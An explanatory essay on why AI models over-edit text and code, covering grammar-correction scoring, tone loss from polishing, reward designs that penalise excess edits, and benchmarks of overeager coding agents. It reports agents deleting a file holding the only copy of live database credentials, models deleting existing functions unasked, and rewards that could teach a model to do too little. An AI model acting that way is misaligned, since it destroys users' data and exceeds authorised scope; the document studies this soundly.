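A memo has no layout stage, so proofreading and copy editing are nearly the same. The table shows the other three levels, each building on the one before.

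| Level | Edited paragraph | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy editing | The new scanners won't arrive until May, which is three weeks later than we planned. Honestly, I'm fed up with the supplier. At this point in time we should maybe hire two scanners, because the April stock count can't wait. | 4 | 4 |
| Stylistic editing | The new scanners won't arrive until May, three weeks later than planned. Honestly, I'm fed up with the supplier. We should maybe hire two scanners, because the April stock count can't wait. | 12 | 4 |
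| Structural editing | We should maybe hire two scanners, because the April stock count can't wait. The new ones won't arrive until May, three weeks later than planned. | 27 | 12 |

Both counts compare the result with the original. A moved word counts as removed in one place and added in another, as it would in most comparison software. Seven of the 27 words in the last row only moved.

Hardly anyone would object to the copy edit. The stylistic edit cuts words that add nothing, but keeps "Honestly" and "maybe" because they are part of how the colleague talks. The structural edit puts the proposal first, which would help a busy manager, and drops the complaint about the supplier. A manager about to renew the supplier's contract might want to read that complaint, and the assistant can't tell from the paragraph who the reader is.

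The counts of words removed and added show how much the colleague has to check, but they don't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Replacing "should maybe" with "must" removes two words and adds one, but it turns a tentative suggestion into a demand.

### Minimal and fluency edits

Researchers who build grammar-correction software similarly distinguish between minimal edits, which fix only what is wrong, and fluency edits, which change as much as needed to make a sentence sound natural. In 2016 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues argued that the field should aim for fluency. *JFLEG* (2017) followed with 1,511 sentences, each with four human rewrites.

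One original sentence is "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". A minimal correction might be "They just create an impression so well that people are drawn to buy it", which is grammatical but awkward. A fluent version might be "They make such a good impression that people feel they have to buy it".

Most tests of minimal editing compare a model's edits with those of a human annotator. Precision, P, is the share of the model's edits that match the annotator's, and recall, R, is the share of the annotator's edits that the model also made. The usual score combines them:

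F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a text has ten errors. One model makes 5 edits and 4 of them are right, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Another makes 20 edits and 8 are right, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8. A score that weights precision and recall equally gives both models 0.53. F0.5, which gives precision more weight, gives the first model 0.67 and the second 0.44.

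*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains the preference for precision. The standard tests use texts by people learning English, and researchers consider a wrong correction worse than a missed error because a learner may trust the correction and learn something false. The colleague with the memo may feel differently. A typo left in a message to a client is embarrassing, but they can reject an unwanted edit if they can see it.

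Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on several thousand sentences, mostly by learners. When they asked only for all errors to be fixed, every model changed too much. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 57.6% | 51.1% | 56.2 |
| Make minimal edits and don't paraphrase | 70.2% | 30.7% | 55.8 |
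| The same, with eight examples | 66.1% | 40.6% | 58.8 |
| The same, with examples and a list of 25 kinds of error | 66.5% | 41.3% | 59.3 |

Asking for minimal edits made the seven models more precise, but they missed many more errors, with recall falling by 6 to 22 points. Examples recovered about half of the recall Opus had lost, presumably because they showed the model what counts as an error. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on code, a similar instruction slightly raised the share of correct repairs, so advice that works for programs may lead to under-editing in prose.

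Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best result, with a prompt that listed what to fix and what to leave alone and included an example that needed no edit. On a separate test set, 82.3% of its edits matched the annotators', about the same as for the best model trained specifically for the task.

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes having a model correct the same text several times and keeping only the edits that recur. This helps because the model is more likely to repeat a correction of a real error than a change made for taste. But the method can't remove an unnecessary change that the model makes every time.

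All these scores treat a sound rewrite as a mistake if the annotator didn't make it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic scores with people's rankings of twelve correction systems. ERRANT, a common score based on matching edits, correlated with the human rankings at 0.39. Adding two sets of fluent corrections by people lowered the correlation to −0.58. Some of Opus's "wrong" edits may therefore be good English, though they would still be excessive for someone who asked only for typos to be fixed.

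### What polishing does to tone and meaning

People usually ask an assistant to "polish" or "improve" a text, which invites more change than "fix the errors". *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested four small open models on thousands of online comments, requests and other messages, with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." The models replaced or removed an average of 10% to 36% of each message, depending on the model. Three of the models were also asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, and they replaced or removed 3% to 6%. By the same measure, the copy edit of the memo paragraph changed 10% and the stylistic edit 30%.

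The heaviest editor, Llama 3.1 8B, removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained any. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. Chen and Chen had a separate model, trained on human ratings, judge how hostile each message was. Its judgments correlated with the human ratings at 0.83 for the original messages, 0.78 after polishing by the lightest editor, Qwen3-14B, and 0.35 after polishing by Llama.

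Many people who ask an assistant to polish an angry message want it to sound less angry, so softening it is what the assistant should do. Softening matters more when the reader needs the anger to judge how serious a problem is. If the memo is changed to say that "there have been some challenges with the supplier", the manager won't learn how bad things are. Asking the models to preserve the exact tone only partly helped. The request had no effect on one model, and when a model did preserve the tone, it changed almost nothing in the text.

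Larger models also have a recognizable style. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words. Each model received three separate instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice, and just rewrite it. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of "I".

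When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction as one another. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. One writer's "I'm absolutely broken" became "Even so, I am absolutely broken". Asking for a rewrite had almost the same effect as asking for an improvement, although the two requests mean different things to an editor.

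Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of their changes by 32%. The instruction did more to limit what they added, such as emotional words, than what they removed, such as "I" and "my". Even with it, the models used fewer words like "because", which could make the reason for a delay less clear in a memo.

In the study where grammar-only edits reversed a student's reason, Abdulhai and colleagues also asked three models for minimal edits to the 86 essays. The models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each kind of word typically changed by less than 5%. The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about claims and evidence, which was a reason to go beyond small corrections. But the students had the same feedback and still kept most of their wording.

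### When the fuller edit is better

Readers often prefer the polished text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 researchers pairs of passages from scientific papers, the original and a version GPT-3.5 had improved. Two people judged each of the 200 pairs. On a scale where 2 is the strongest preference, they favored the improved version by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. They were closer to neutral on authenticity (0.12) and trustworthiness (0.08), where some readers clearly favored the originals and others the improved versions.

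*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among 69 readers trained in machine learning. Each reader saw three summaries of the same paper, and readers chose the human summary that a model had edited 45% of the time. They chose the original summary and one written entirely by a model just over a quarter of the time each. The model had a clear brief, including a length of 150 to 200 words and a list of what the summary should contain, but a request to "tidy this up" doesn't provide one.

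Nobody in either study asked the writers whether the new version still said what they meant. A reader can see that a sentence is clear without knowing that its claim has changed.

Some writers want the fuller edit. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, heavy users of a model noticed that their essays had lost their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote unaided. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that some writers like to start from a model's draft, while others prefer to write alone. Those who edited a draft brought it closer to their own style, but it still resembled the model's writing more than their own. An assistant therefore can't count on the colleague to put their voice back into a full rewrite.

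How much an assistant should change depends partly on who will read the text. It can safely remove the author's habits of speech from a notice to customers, but not from a condolence letter. It also depends on whose text it is. Instructions for the office printer don't need to sound like anyone in particular, but a personal statement is supposed to show what its author is like.

Someone who writes in a second language may be grateful for a version that sounds natural, and a grammatical sentence that still sounds odd would help them little. But if they are practising for an exam, they need to see their mistakes, and a rewrite would hide them. The assistant shouldn't assume from a few errors that the writer wants a different style, because fluent writers make typos too.

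Specific wording in the request outweighs all of this. "Fix the typos" calls for a copy edit at most, while "make this sound more professional" allows the assistant to change the tone. "Tidy this up" falls between the two, so the assistant has to rely more on the other clues.

### Letting the writer choose

An assistant can edit at more than one level if it keeps the levels separate. CIEP notes that copyeditors usually mark their edits with Track Changes, the Word feature that shows each insertion and deletion. At the light level described in the textbook *A Quick Guide to Editing*, the editor leaves more decisions to the writer by pointing out wordy passages without revising them.

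Some writing software works similarly. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes an editor that shows the original beside the proposed version, with the differences highlighted, and changes nothing until the writer confirms. Writers can alter a suggestion before accepting it and can restore any earlier version. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers ask for a suggestion when they want one, and can accept it only as far as the next punctuation mark.

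For the memo, the assistant could make the four corrections and send this with it:

"I corrected four words and left everything else as you wrote it. You could also cut 'At this point in time' and open with the proposal to hire scanners so your manager sees it first. I've marked both as suggestions. If the memo is going outside the company, you may want to reconsider the line about the supplier."

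Each suggestion makes sense without the other, so the colleague can accept the cut and reject the reordering, or ignore both and send the memo. If the assistant mixed the changes together, the colleague would have to sort through 27 deleted words and 12 new ones to restore the line about the supplier.

Marked changes also let the writer catch a change in meaning, such as the one to the student's reason, before anyone else reads the text. They are hard to read when most of the words have changed, so a colleague who asked for a rewrite should get a clean copy with the original beside it.

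## Training models to stop at the right point

Users have to repeat "keep as much of the original as possible" in every request, and the instruction prevents only some of the unnecessary edits. Developers could instead train models to make smaller edits by default. Understanding why models over-edit would help developers do this.

### Why models over-edit

The best-tested explanation is the scoring used in reinforcement learning, a common way to train coding models. If the score depends only on whether the program passes its tests, a one-line repair and a 60-line rewrite that both pass get the same score.

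*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models with such a score in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. The models got better at repairing programs but made larger edits. In Verilog, the share of the larger model's repairs that worked rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, while the share that worked without being larger than the known repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

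*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training also makes models worse at leaving correct code alone. A model with 4 billion parameters returned 30.6% of correct programs unchanged before the training and 19.3% after it. The researchers call the tests-only score the root cause of over-editing, but their results don't establish that. On new problems with a single faulty line, the same model changed an average of 15.3 lines before the training and 13.8 after it, so much of the habit was already there, perhaps because the model's maker had used similar training.

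A second explanation, which Gloaguen and colleagues suggested but didn't test, is that training tasks nearly always require a change. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest this is only part of the explanation. Every program in their main training set contained a bug, yet using a different score raised the share of correct programs the model left alone to 48.0%. Adding correct programs to the training set also made the model's edits more precise, so the mix of tasks seems to matter too.

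Human raters may also favour longer answers, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to do more than people asked. None of these experiments used human ratings, so the link to over-editing is still conjecture. The effect might differ between prose and code. Readers often preferred the polished version of a text, while developers who compared two working repairs usually found the smaller one easier to review.

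Models may also pick up habits from the code they learn from, but the evidence for this is thin. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on the subject, found one paper that linked hard-to-maintain training code to hard-to-maintain output, and only as a possible explanation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a more direct test on deletions. They suspected that models leave old code in place because training includes too few examples of removing it, so they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 12,821 added deletion examples, which made up 0.7% of the training text. On tasks that required only deletion, the share in which the model left behind code it should have deleted fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, and its success rate rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. But it also deleted too much in 16.8% of tasks, up from 10.6%.

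### Subtracting the excess from the score

Zhu and colleagues tried to train the habit away. They took a small model, Qwen3-4B, and gave it 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted faults. The model wrote 16 repairs for each program. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and a repair that passed scored:

reward = 0.1 − excess

The excess is the same measure that they used to compare models.

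In the earlier example of a 50-token function with one wrong token, suppose the model replaces that token and adds 5 others. Its version has 55 tokens and differs from the broken one by 6, a distance of 0.109. The smallest repair has a distance of 0.02, so the excess is 0.089 and the reward is 0.011. If the model adds a 30-token input check instead of the 5 tokens, the excess is 0.37 and the reward is −0.27, which is lower than the reward for a failed repair even though the function now works.

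Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 has this problem. An owner whose page is broken would rather have a bulky repair than none, so the rule describes poorly what owners want. It can still be useful in training, because the model may find a smaller repair on another attempt. The rule also gives the model no credit for returning the code unchanged. Unchanged code still fails its tests and scores −0.2, whereas the rule that Zhong and colleagues used could give it almost 0.60.

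The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the smallest repair. In the second, the model wrote eight repairs and learned to imitate the three smallest that worked. In the third, it learned to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest. The last column shows how much the model's score on a general programming test changed from its starting value of 32.6%.

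| Training method | Correct, familiar bug types | Correct, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest repair | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer smallest to largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

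The first method looks best only on kinds of bugs the model has already seen. The model seems to have learned to reverse particular faults, and its tiny excess was measured only on repairs that worked. On new bug types, the other three methods were about equally likely to produce a working repair, but reinforcement learning did so with about half the excess of the other two and no loss of general coding skill.

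Both parts of the reward helped. The model repaired 73.5% of the new bugs with an excess of 0.189 when scored only on correctness, and 77.5% with an excess of 0.070 when scored only on edit size. The edit-size score ignores whether the program works, but the model could still learn to fix bugs from it because the smallest repair in this data was also a correct one. Adding a penalty for complicated code made the edits larger, with an excess of 0.151.

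Zhu and colleagues also tried training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original model unchanged. The largest adapter they tested nearly matched full training, with 79.7% correct and an excess of 0.051, while the smallest got only 73.8% correct, with an excess of 0.166. They conclude that editing minimally is mostly a preference that a model can learn, rather than a new coding skill.

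The preference also carried over to real bugs in Java, although the training used planted bugs in Python. The average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of working repairs barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. Because so few repairs worked, this is weak evidence about models that people would use for such bugs.

### Gentler penalties

Ke and colleagues designed a reward under which a working repair always beats a failed one. A failed repair scores 0, and a working one scores:

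reward = 1 − 0.05 × P

The penalty P lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the edit is large compared with the model's other working repairs of the same program. Even with the largest penalty, a working repair scores about 0.95. Small differences in score still matter because training compares attempts at the same task with one another. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts work, so that the model first learns to repair the program.

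The table shows results for the larger of the two models. A minimal repair here is one that works and is no larger than the known repair.

| Training | Python: working | Python: minimal | Verilog: working | Verilog: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
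| Tests and size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The Verilog result probably overstates the method's performance, since the test bugs and the training bugs came from the same collection of programs. The strength of the penalty mattered more than its timing. When the researchers raised it from 0.05 to 0.25, working repairs in Python fell to 88.8% and minimal ones to 77.9%. Applying the weaker penalty from the start barely changed the figures.

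Zhan and colleagues tested the same penalty on newer models. Compared with tests-only training, it lowered the share of working repairs from 63.9% to 59.3% in a 9-billion-parameter model, but raised it slightly in a model three times as large. They point out that an edit's size is a poor guide to whether it works, so a model that favors small edits can fail to fix the bug.

Their own reward gives credit for lines that repair a fault. For each fault, the researchers take the known repair of the whole program, replace the part that fixes that fault with the model's lines, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the model has repaired the fault, and the researchers count how many of its lines the repair needed. Two thirds of the reward comes from passing the tests and one third from this more detailed score. Trained with this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model repaired 55.3% of the programs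 and changed 3.0 lines on average, compared with 55.1% and 13.8 lines when it was trained only on passing the tests.

The training also changed how the models reasoned about correct code. The 9-billion-parameter model suggested 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 10.8 after tests-only training. It left the program unchanged in 68% of the cases where it suggested the most bugs and 21% of those where it suggested the fewest. Leaving code alone seems to depend on checking suspected bugs and ruling them out, which takes more work than declaring the code correct at first sight. The model still edited about half of the correct programs.

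### Changing what the model imitates

Supervised training can also reward a model for preserving the original code. Normally, the model learns to predict the corrected program one token at a time, and every token counts equally. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave double weight to the tokens that the corrected program shares with the broken one. In one real bug, a loop stopped early because it used "break" instead of "continue". A model with ordinary training fixed this but added an unnecessary check for empty values, while the model trained with PAFT changed only that word.

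On a set of real Java bugs, PAFT raised one model's share of working repairs from 6.1% with ordinary training to 10.1%, and cut the average edit from 93.5 characters to 80.7. PAFT's other training changes, without the double weight, gave 8.3% and an average edit of 111.2 characters.

Quadruple weight was worse, with 8.2% working and 106.9 characters. The model may have learned mostly to copy unchanged tokens and little about the repair. If a corrected program has 50 tokens and 45 of them are unchanged, the 5 new tokens make up 10% of the total training weight. Doubling the weight on the unchanged tokens reduces this share to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, and quadrupling it reduces the share to 2.7%.

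Another proposal is to strip unneeded code from the examples before training. A model trained on records of agents at work imitates every step in them. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that a good final patch therefore doesn't make up for redundant steps on the way to it.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the unneeded parts of a patch. In one example, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel by changing 21 lines, when 3 would have been enough. Some of the extra changes were left over from two failed attempts. The program tries removing whole attempts first, then files, then single edits, and keeps a removal only if the tests still pass. It shortened agents' patches for Linux bugs by 17.9% to 32.9%, depending on the agent software.

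Mathai and colleagues cleaned finished patches but didn't train a model on the results. In the closest tests of such training, a model imitates its own smallest working repairs. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, the 9-billion-parameter model's average edit fell from 13.7 lines to 7.2, while their reward cut it to 3.0. Leaner examples therefore seem to help, but less than a reward does.

Cutting too much from the examples could also do harm. If somebody removed the steps where an agent timed the slow page and found the repeated query, a model could learn to rewrite queries without measuring anything.

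### When there is no smallest answer

All of these methods rely on either a known correct repair or tests that separate success from failure, and a request like "make it faster" provides neither. Without them, the smallest possible edit to the slow page is no edit, and a training program that counts any gain as success would reward an agent for doing very little.

Suppose a model makes three attempts at speeding up the page. The first changes a single line and cuts the load time to 7.8 seconds, the second does Step A, and the third does Steps A and B. A reward like Ke and colleagues', which penalizes larger edits, gives the highest score to the smallest edit that succeeds, so the result depends on what counts as success. If any gain counts, the one-line change scores highest. If the page has to load in under three seconds, Step A does, and if the limit is a second and a half, Steps A and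 B together do.

Ke and colleagues' penalty compares a model's attempts with one another, so it doesn't need a known repair. A company with a realistic standard for each task could use the penalty for requests like this one, but it is difficult to find out what standards people have.

### Learning from what people keep

Companies that run coding assistants can see which edits people accept, dismiss or undo. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft uses such records for a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. One principle of Microsoft's team is that a correct edit can still be unwanted, so the model can return an empty response when it has nothing useful to suggest. The team applied this principle in both selecting training data and testing. Anthropic's guides to its 2026 models instead address overengineering through prompts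 that developers add themselves.

Microsoft compared versions of the system with real users. With the final model and some changes to the editor, people dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions than with the previous version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The amount of suggested code that people accepted and kept also appeared to fall slightly, though that could be chance too. In another comparison, the team kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, which cut dismissals by 22.40%.

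A company could therefore reduce dismissals just by offering less. A model trained only to avoid dismissals might learn to make no suggestions, much as a size penalty can teach a model to leave code unchanged. Counting the code that people keep guards against this, but it favors longer suggestions because they give people more to keep. Microsoft used these counts to compare versions of the system and trained the model on verdicts from another language model.

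*NES* (2025) describes a system that learns from developers' editing histories. Its models first learn to imitate about 200,000 recorded edits, then receive a reward for matching what the developer did next, with partial credit for coming close. This avoids the problem of silence, since the developer's edit is the target. But what a developer did may differ from what they would have accepted from an assistant.

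For longer tasks, the most useful record may be what people change after accepting a patch. If the page's owner keeps Step A but removes the cache the same afternoon, the agent's maker learns which part was unwanted. This record reveals little about missing work, though, because an owner who settles for a 7.8-second page without complaining leaves the same record as a satisfied one.

### Graders and simulated owners

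A training program can also have a language model grade each answer, as Microsoft's does. The grader considers whether an edit is correct, necessary and complete, among other criteria. The team suspected that a single grader would apply some criteria less reliably if it had to enforce them all, so it added a way to target particular failures while the main grader handled common cases.

In one of Microsoft's tests, people labelled suggestions as good, acceptable or bad, with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0. The test covers both suggestions the model must make and ones it must avoid, so a model can't do well by staying silent or constantly interrupting.

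A grader for the slow page could work the same way, giving credit for reaching the required load time, keeping the figures correct and telling the owner what remains slow, and subtracting points for unrelated edits. Whoever writes the grading instructions would still have to decide how many lines of unrelated edits cancel out a second of saved load time. Microsoft's results don't show how much the grader helped, because the new system differed from the old one in many other ways.

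Simulated users could supply the missing standard. Researchers have used them to train models to ask better questions, and the same approach could teach a model when to stop. Each simulated user would have a hidden standard, such as three seconds or one and a half seconds, and would hint at it in earlier messages. The model would earn points for meeting the standard and lose points for the work it made the user review.

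The model would then learn whatever mix of owners its designers had chosen. Suppose again that meeting the standard is worth 10 points, that Step A subtracts 1, and that A and B together subtract 4. If 70% of the simulated owners want the page to load in under three seconds, 20% want under one and a half, and 10% want it as fast as possible, Step A alone scores an average of 6 points and A with B scores 5. Without any hints, the model learns to stop after A. If 30% of real owners would accept three seconds and 60% want one and a half, stopping after A scores 2 points, while A with B would still score 5. Records of what real people keep and reject could help designers choose a more realistic mix.

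### Tasks where nothing should change

A model also needs practice at recognising when the work is already done. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents with pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect. The agent should act in one task and hold back in the other, so an agent that always acts or never acts fails half of the tasks.

The same design would suit training. A pair of examples for the slow page could use the same message, "make it faster because visitors give up waiting", once with a page that takes 8.0 seconds and once with a page that a colleague has already brought down to 2.4. The model would have to measure the page to know which it had. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that this practice would also improve ordinary repairs, because the models they trained that made the most precise edits to broken code also tended to leave correct code alone most often.

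When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents that they could leave fixed code alone, the agents also left more half-fixed code alone. The training set may therefore need a third version of the page, in which the colleague's repair is only half finished and the load time is still 5.2 seconds.

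## Testing whether a model stops at the right point

A company that trains a model to make smaller edits has to check that the model hasn't just learned to do less. If a test contains only cases where models tend to do too much, a model that changes nothing gets a perfect score.

A sound test includes cases where the model should keep working and cases where it should stop sooner, and it counts stopping too late and stopping too early separately. Each case needs a right answer, which can come from a real limit, such as a time-out, or from several people who agree on what the request called for. The case must give the model enough information to work out that answer without stating it.

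### Tests that give away the boundary

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that a test can easily give the answer away. Their test, OverEager-Gen, checks whether agents take actions that an ordinary request doesn't authorise. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the login details for a live database. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the study deleted the login details too.

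Each scenario contains traps, which are forbidden actions that a program can detect from the agent's commands and from copies of the files before and after the run. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. The researchers tested each scenario with three scripts that do the task, ranging from cautious to reckless, and kept the scenario only if the cautious script triggered fewer traps than the reckless one.

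They then tested what happens when the prompt states the authorised scope. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a section headed "Scope of consent", and ran both in Claude Code with three models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
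| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

If the prompt states the scope of the work, the test measures only whether the agent obeys a stated limit. That is worth knowing, because broken limits were the most common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. But the test doesn't show whether the agent can infer an unstated limit, which it has to do when an owner writes only "make it faster."

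The effect is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers picked these 76 scenarios by hand, and when they repeated part of the experiment with a different random seed, the 21.1% figure fell to 6.6%. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance. A test of whether a model can infer the boundary should still leave it unstated, because even a small hint makes a good score hard to interpret.

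### Differences between agent products

The main set also allowed Qu and colleagues to run the same model in different products. The table shows the share of overeager runs.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

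OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks, the highest share of the four products, so its low rates didn't come from avoiding work. The researchers credit its habit of asking before it continues, but that explanation is uncertain because they had switched off confirmation prompts in all four.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reversed the ranking. OpenHands was the most overeager product, at 36.2% on average across five models, while the other three averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate for OpenHands was 42.8%.

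The two tests count different things. *SNARE* also flags any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file unasked, even if the user would have welcomed it, so leaving behind a page of notes counts the same as deleting the login details. It also adds small pressures to the prompts and spends more of its runs on the kinds of scenario in which the agent has already overreached. Its rates therefore show how often researchers can provoke overreach, which is probably more often than it happens in daily use.

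Someone choosing a product shouldn't rely on either ranking, but both tests show that the software around a model matters a great deal. In the follow-up, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation and the model for 21%. A company should therefore test the whole product its customers will use.

### Patches that pass the tests but get rejected

Most coding benchmarks score a patch by running a test suite, but a needlessly large or incomplete patch can still pass.

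METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by agents and 47 written by human developers, without being told which were which. The projects had accepted the human patches years earlier.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that figure as the highest score an agent could expect. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

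Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, were too wordy or ignored its conventions. Because the rejection rate counts patches that miss the problem together with wordy ones, a developer can't tell from the rate alone whether the model should do more or less. The rate also leaves out some of the excess, because METR removed leftover debugging files before the review.

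The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise a patch after feedback. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. This seems to be less common in SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid patches for only one of 27 bug reports.

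### Real requests and the ones that tests leave out

SWE-bench tasks start from bug reports, which are usually longer than a request like "make it faster". *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected shorter requests by giving 458 programmers a free tool that edits highlighted code. One user wrote "fix this", and another asked the tool to "optimize the computation by better batching the latter part". The model under test receives the request, the whole file, the highlighted passage and the cursor position. Varying how much of this context the model saw changed its success rate by up to 11 percentage points.

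Users accepted 2,672 edits, from which the researchers kept only 109 problems and then translated them to make 540. They limited the set to two programming languages and removed near-duplicates, trivial requests, matters of style, and problems that were hard to test or still too ambiguous after the test writers had looked at the highlighted code. This filtering makes the scores more reliable, but it removes most requests like "tidy this up", where the stopping point is hardest to judge.

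A model solves a problem if its code passes every test the researchers wrote for that problem. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) examined these tests and those of CanItEdit, an older benchmark of 105 handwritten problems. Of the more than 150 benchmarks they started with, only these two used human-written instructions for general code editing and ran tests on the result.

A typical EDIT-Bench problem has four tests, compared with 13 in CanItEdit. In 39 of the 91 problems that could be run, the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines, and 59% of those test suites wouldn't detect a change outside the requested part. In one problem, the model must add dropout, a step that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout steps, so a model that also changed the size of other layers would still pass.

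The tests also reject some correct answers. All 40 models failed on the same 15 problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of these failures to the benchmark. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, although the sum is 7. The models were at fault on the other four problems. One of these was a request to add a function that saves a table, and five of the 12 models the researchers examined deleted the existing function that prints it.

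They recommend that future benchmarks also check whether the edit broke any existing behavior. For the slow page, a benchmark would time the page and also test that its figures are still correct and current.

### A test built from pairs

A test of whether a model stops at the right point can give it the same request in two cases that call for different amounts of work. In both cases here, the owner writes "make it faster", the page takes 8.0 seconds, and the code is the same. Only the project's notes and settings differ.

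In the first setting, according to the notes, readers were happy last month, when the page took three seconds to load, and the figures must always be current. The right response is Step A alone, which cuts the load time to 2.4 seconds. The cache in Step B would break the rule about current figures. In the second setting, the page appears on a wall display that times out after 1.5 seconds, and hour-old figures are fine according to the notes. The agent needs both steps, which cut the load time to 1.4 seconds. Neither setting specifies how much code the agent should change.

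Suppose the test has 100 such pairs, or 200 cases, and a model passes a pair only if it gets both cases right. The table compares four imaginary models. For simplicity, in each case, a model makes either the small change or the large one.

| Model | Too much, in 100 small-change cases | Too little, in 100 large-change cases | Cases passed | Pairs passed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the small change | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
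| Always makes the large change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Reads the setting, with some mistakes | 20 | 30 | 150 | 56 | 0.5 |

The first three models ignore the setting, yet each passes half of the cases. Counting pairs exposes the two with a fixed habit, but the random one still passes a quarter of them by luck. Sensitivity to context catches all three:

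sensitivity = share of large-change cases where the model makes the large change − share of small-change cases where it does so

The last model makes the large change in 70 of the 100 cases that need it and in 20 of the 100 that don't, so its sensitivity is 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. A model that was always right in both settings would score 1. The figure of 56 passed pairs (0.8 × 0.7 of the 100) is correct only if the model's mistakes in the two settings are unrelated. Depending on how the mistakes overlap, it could pass anywhere from 50 to 70 pairs.

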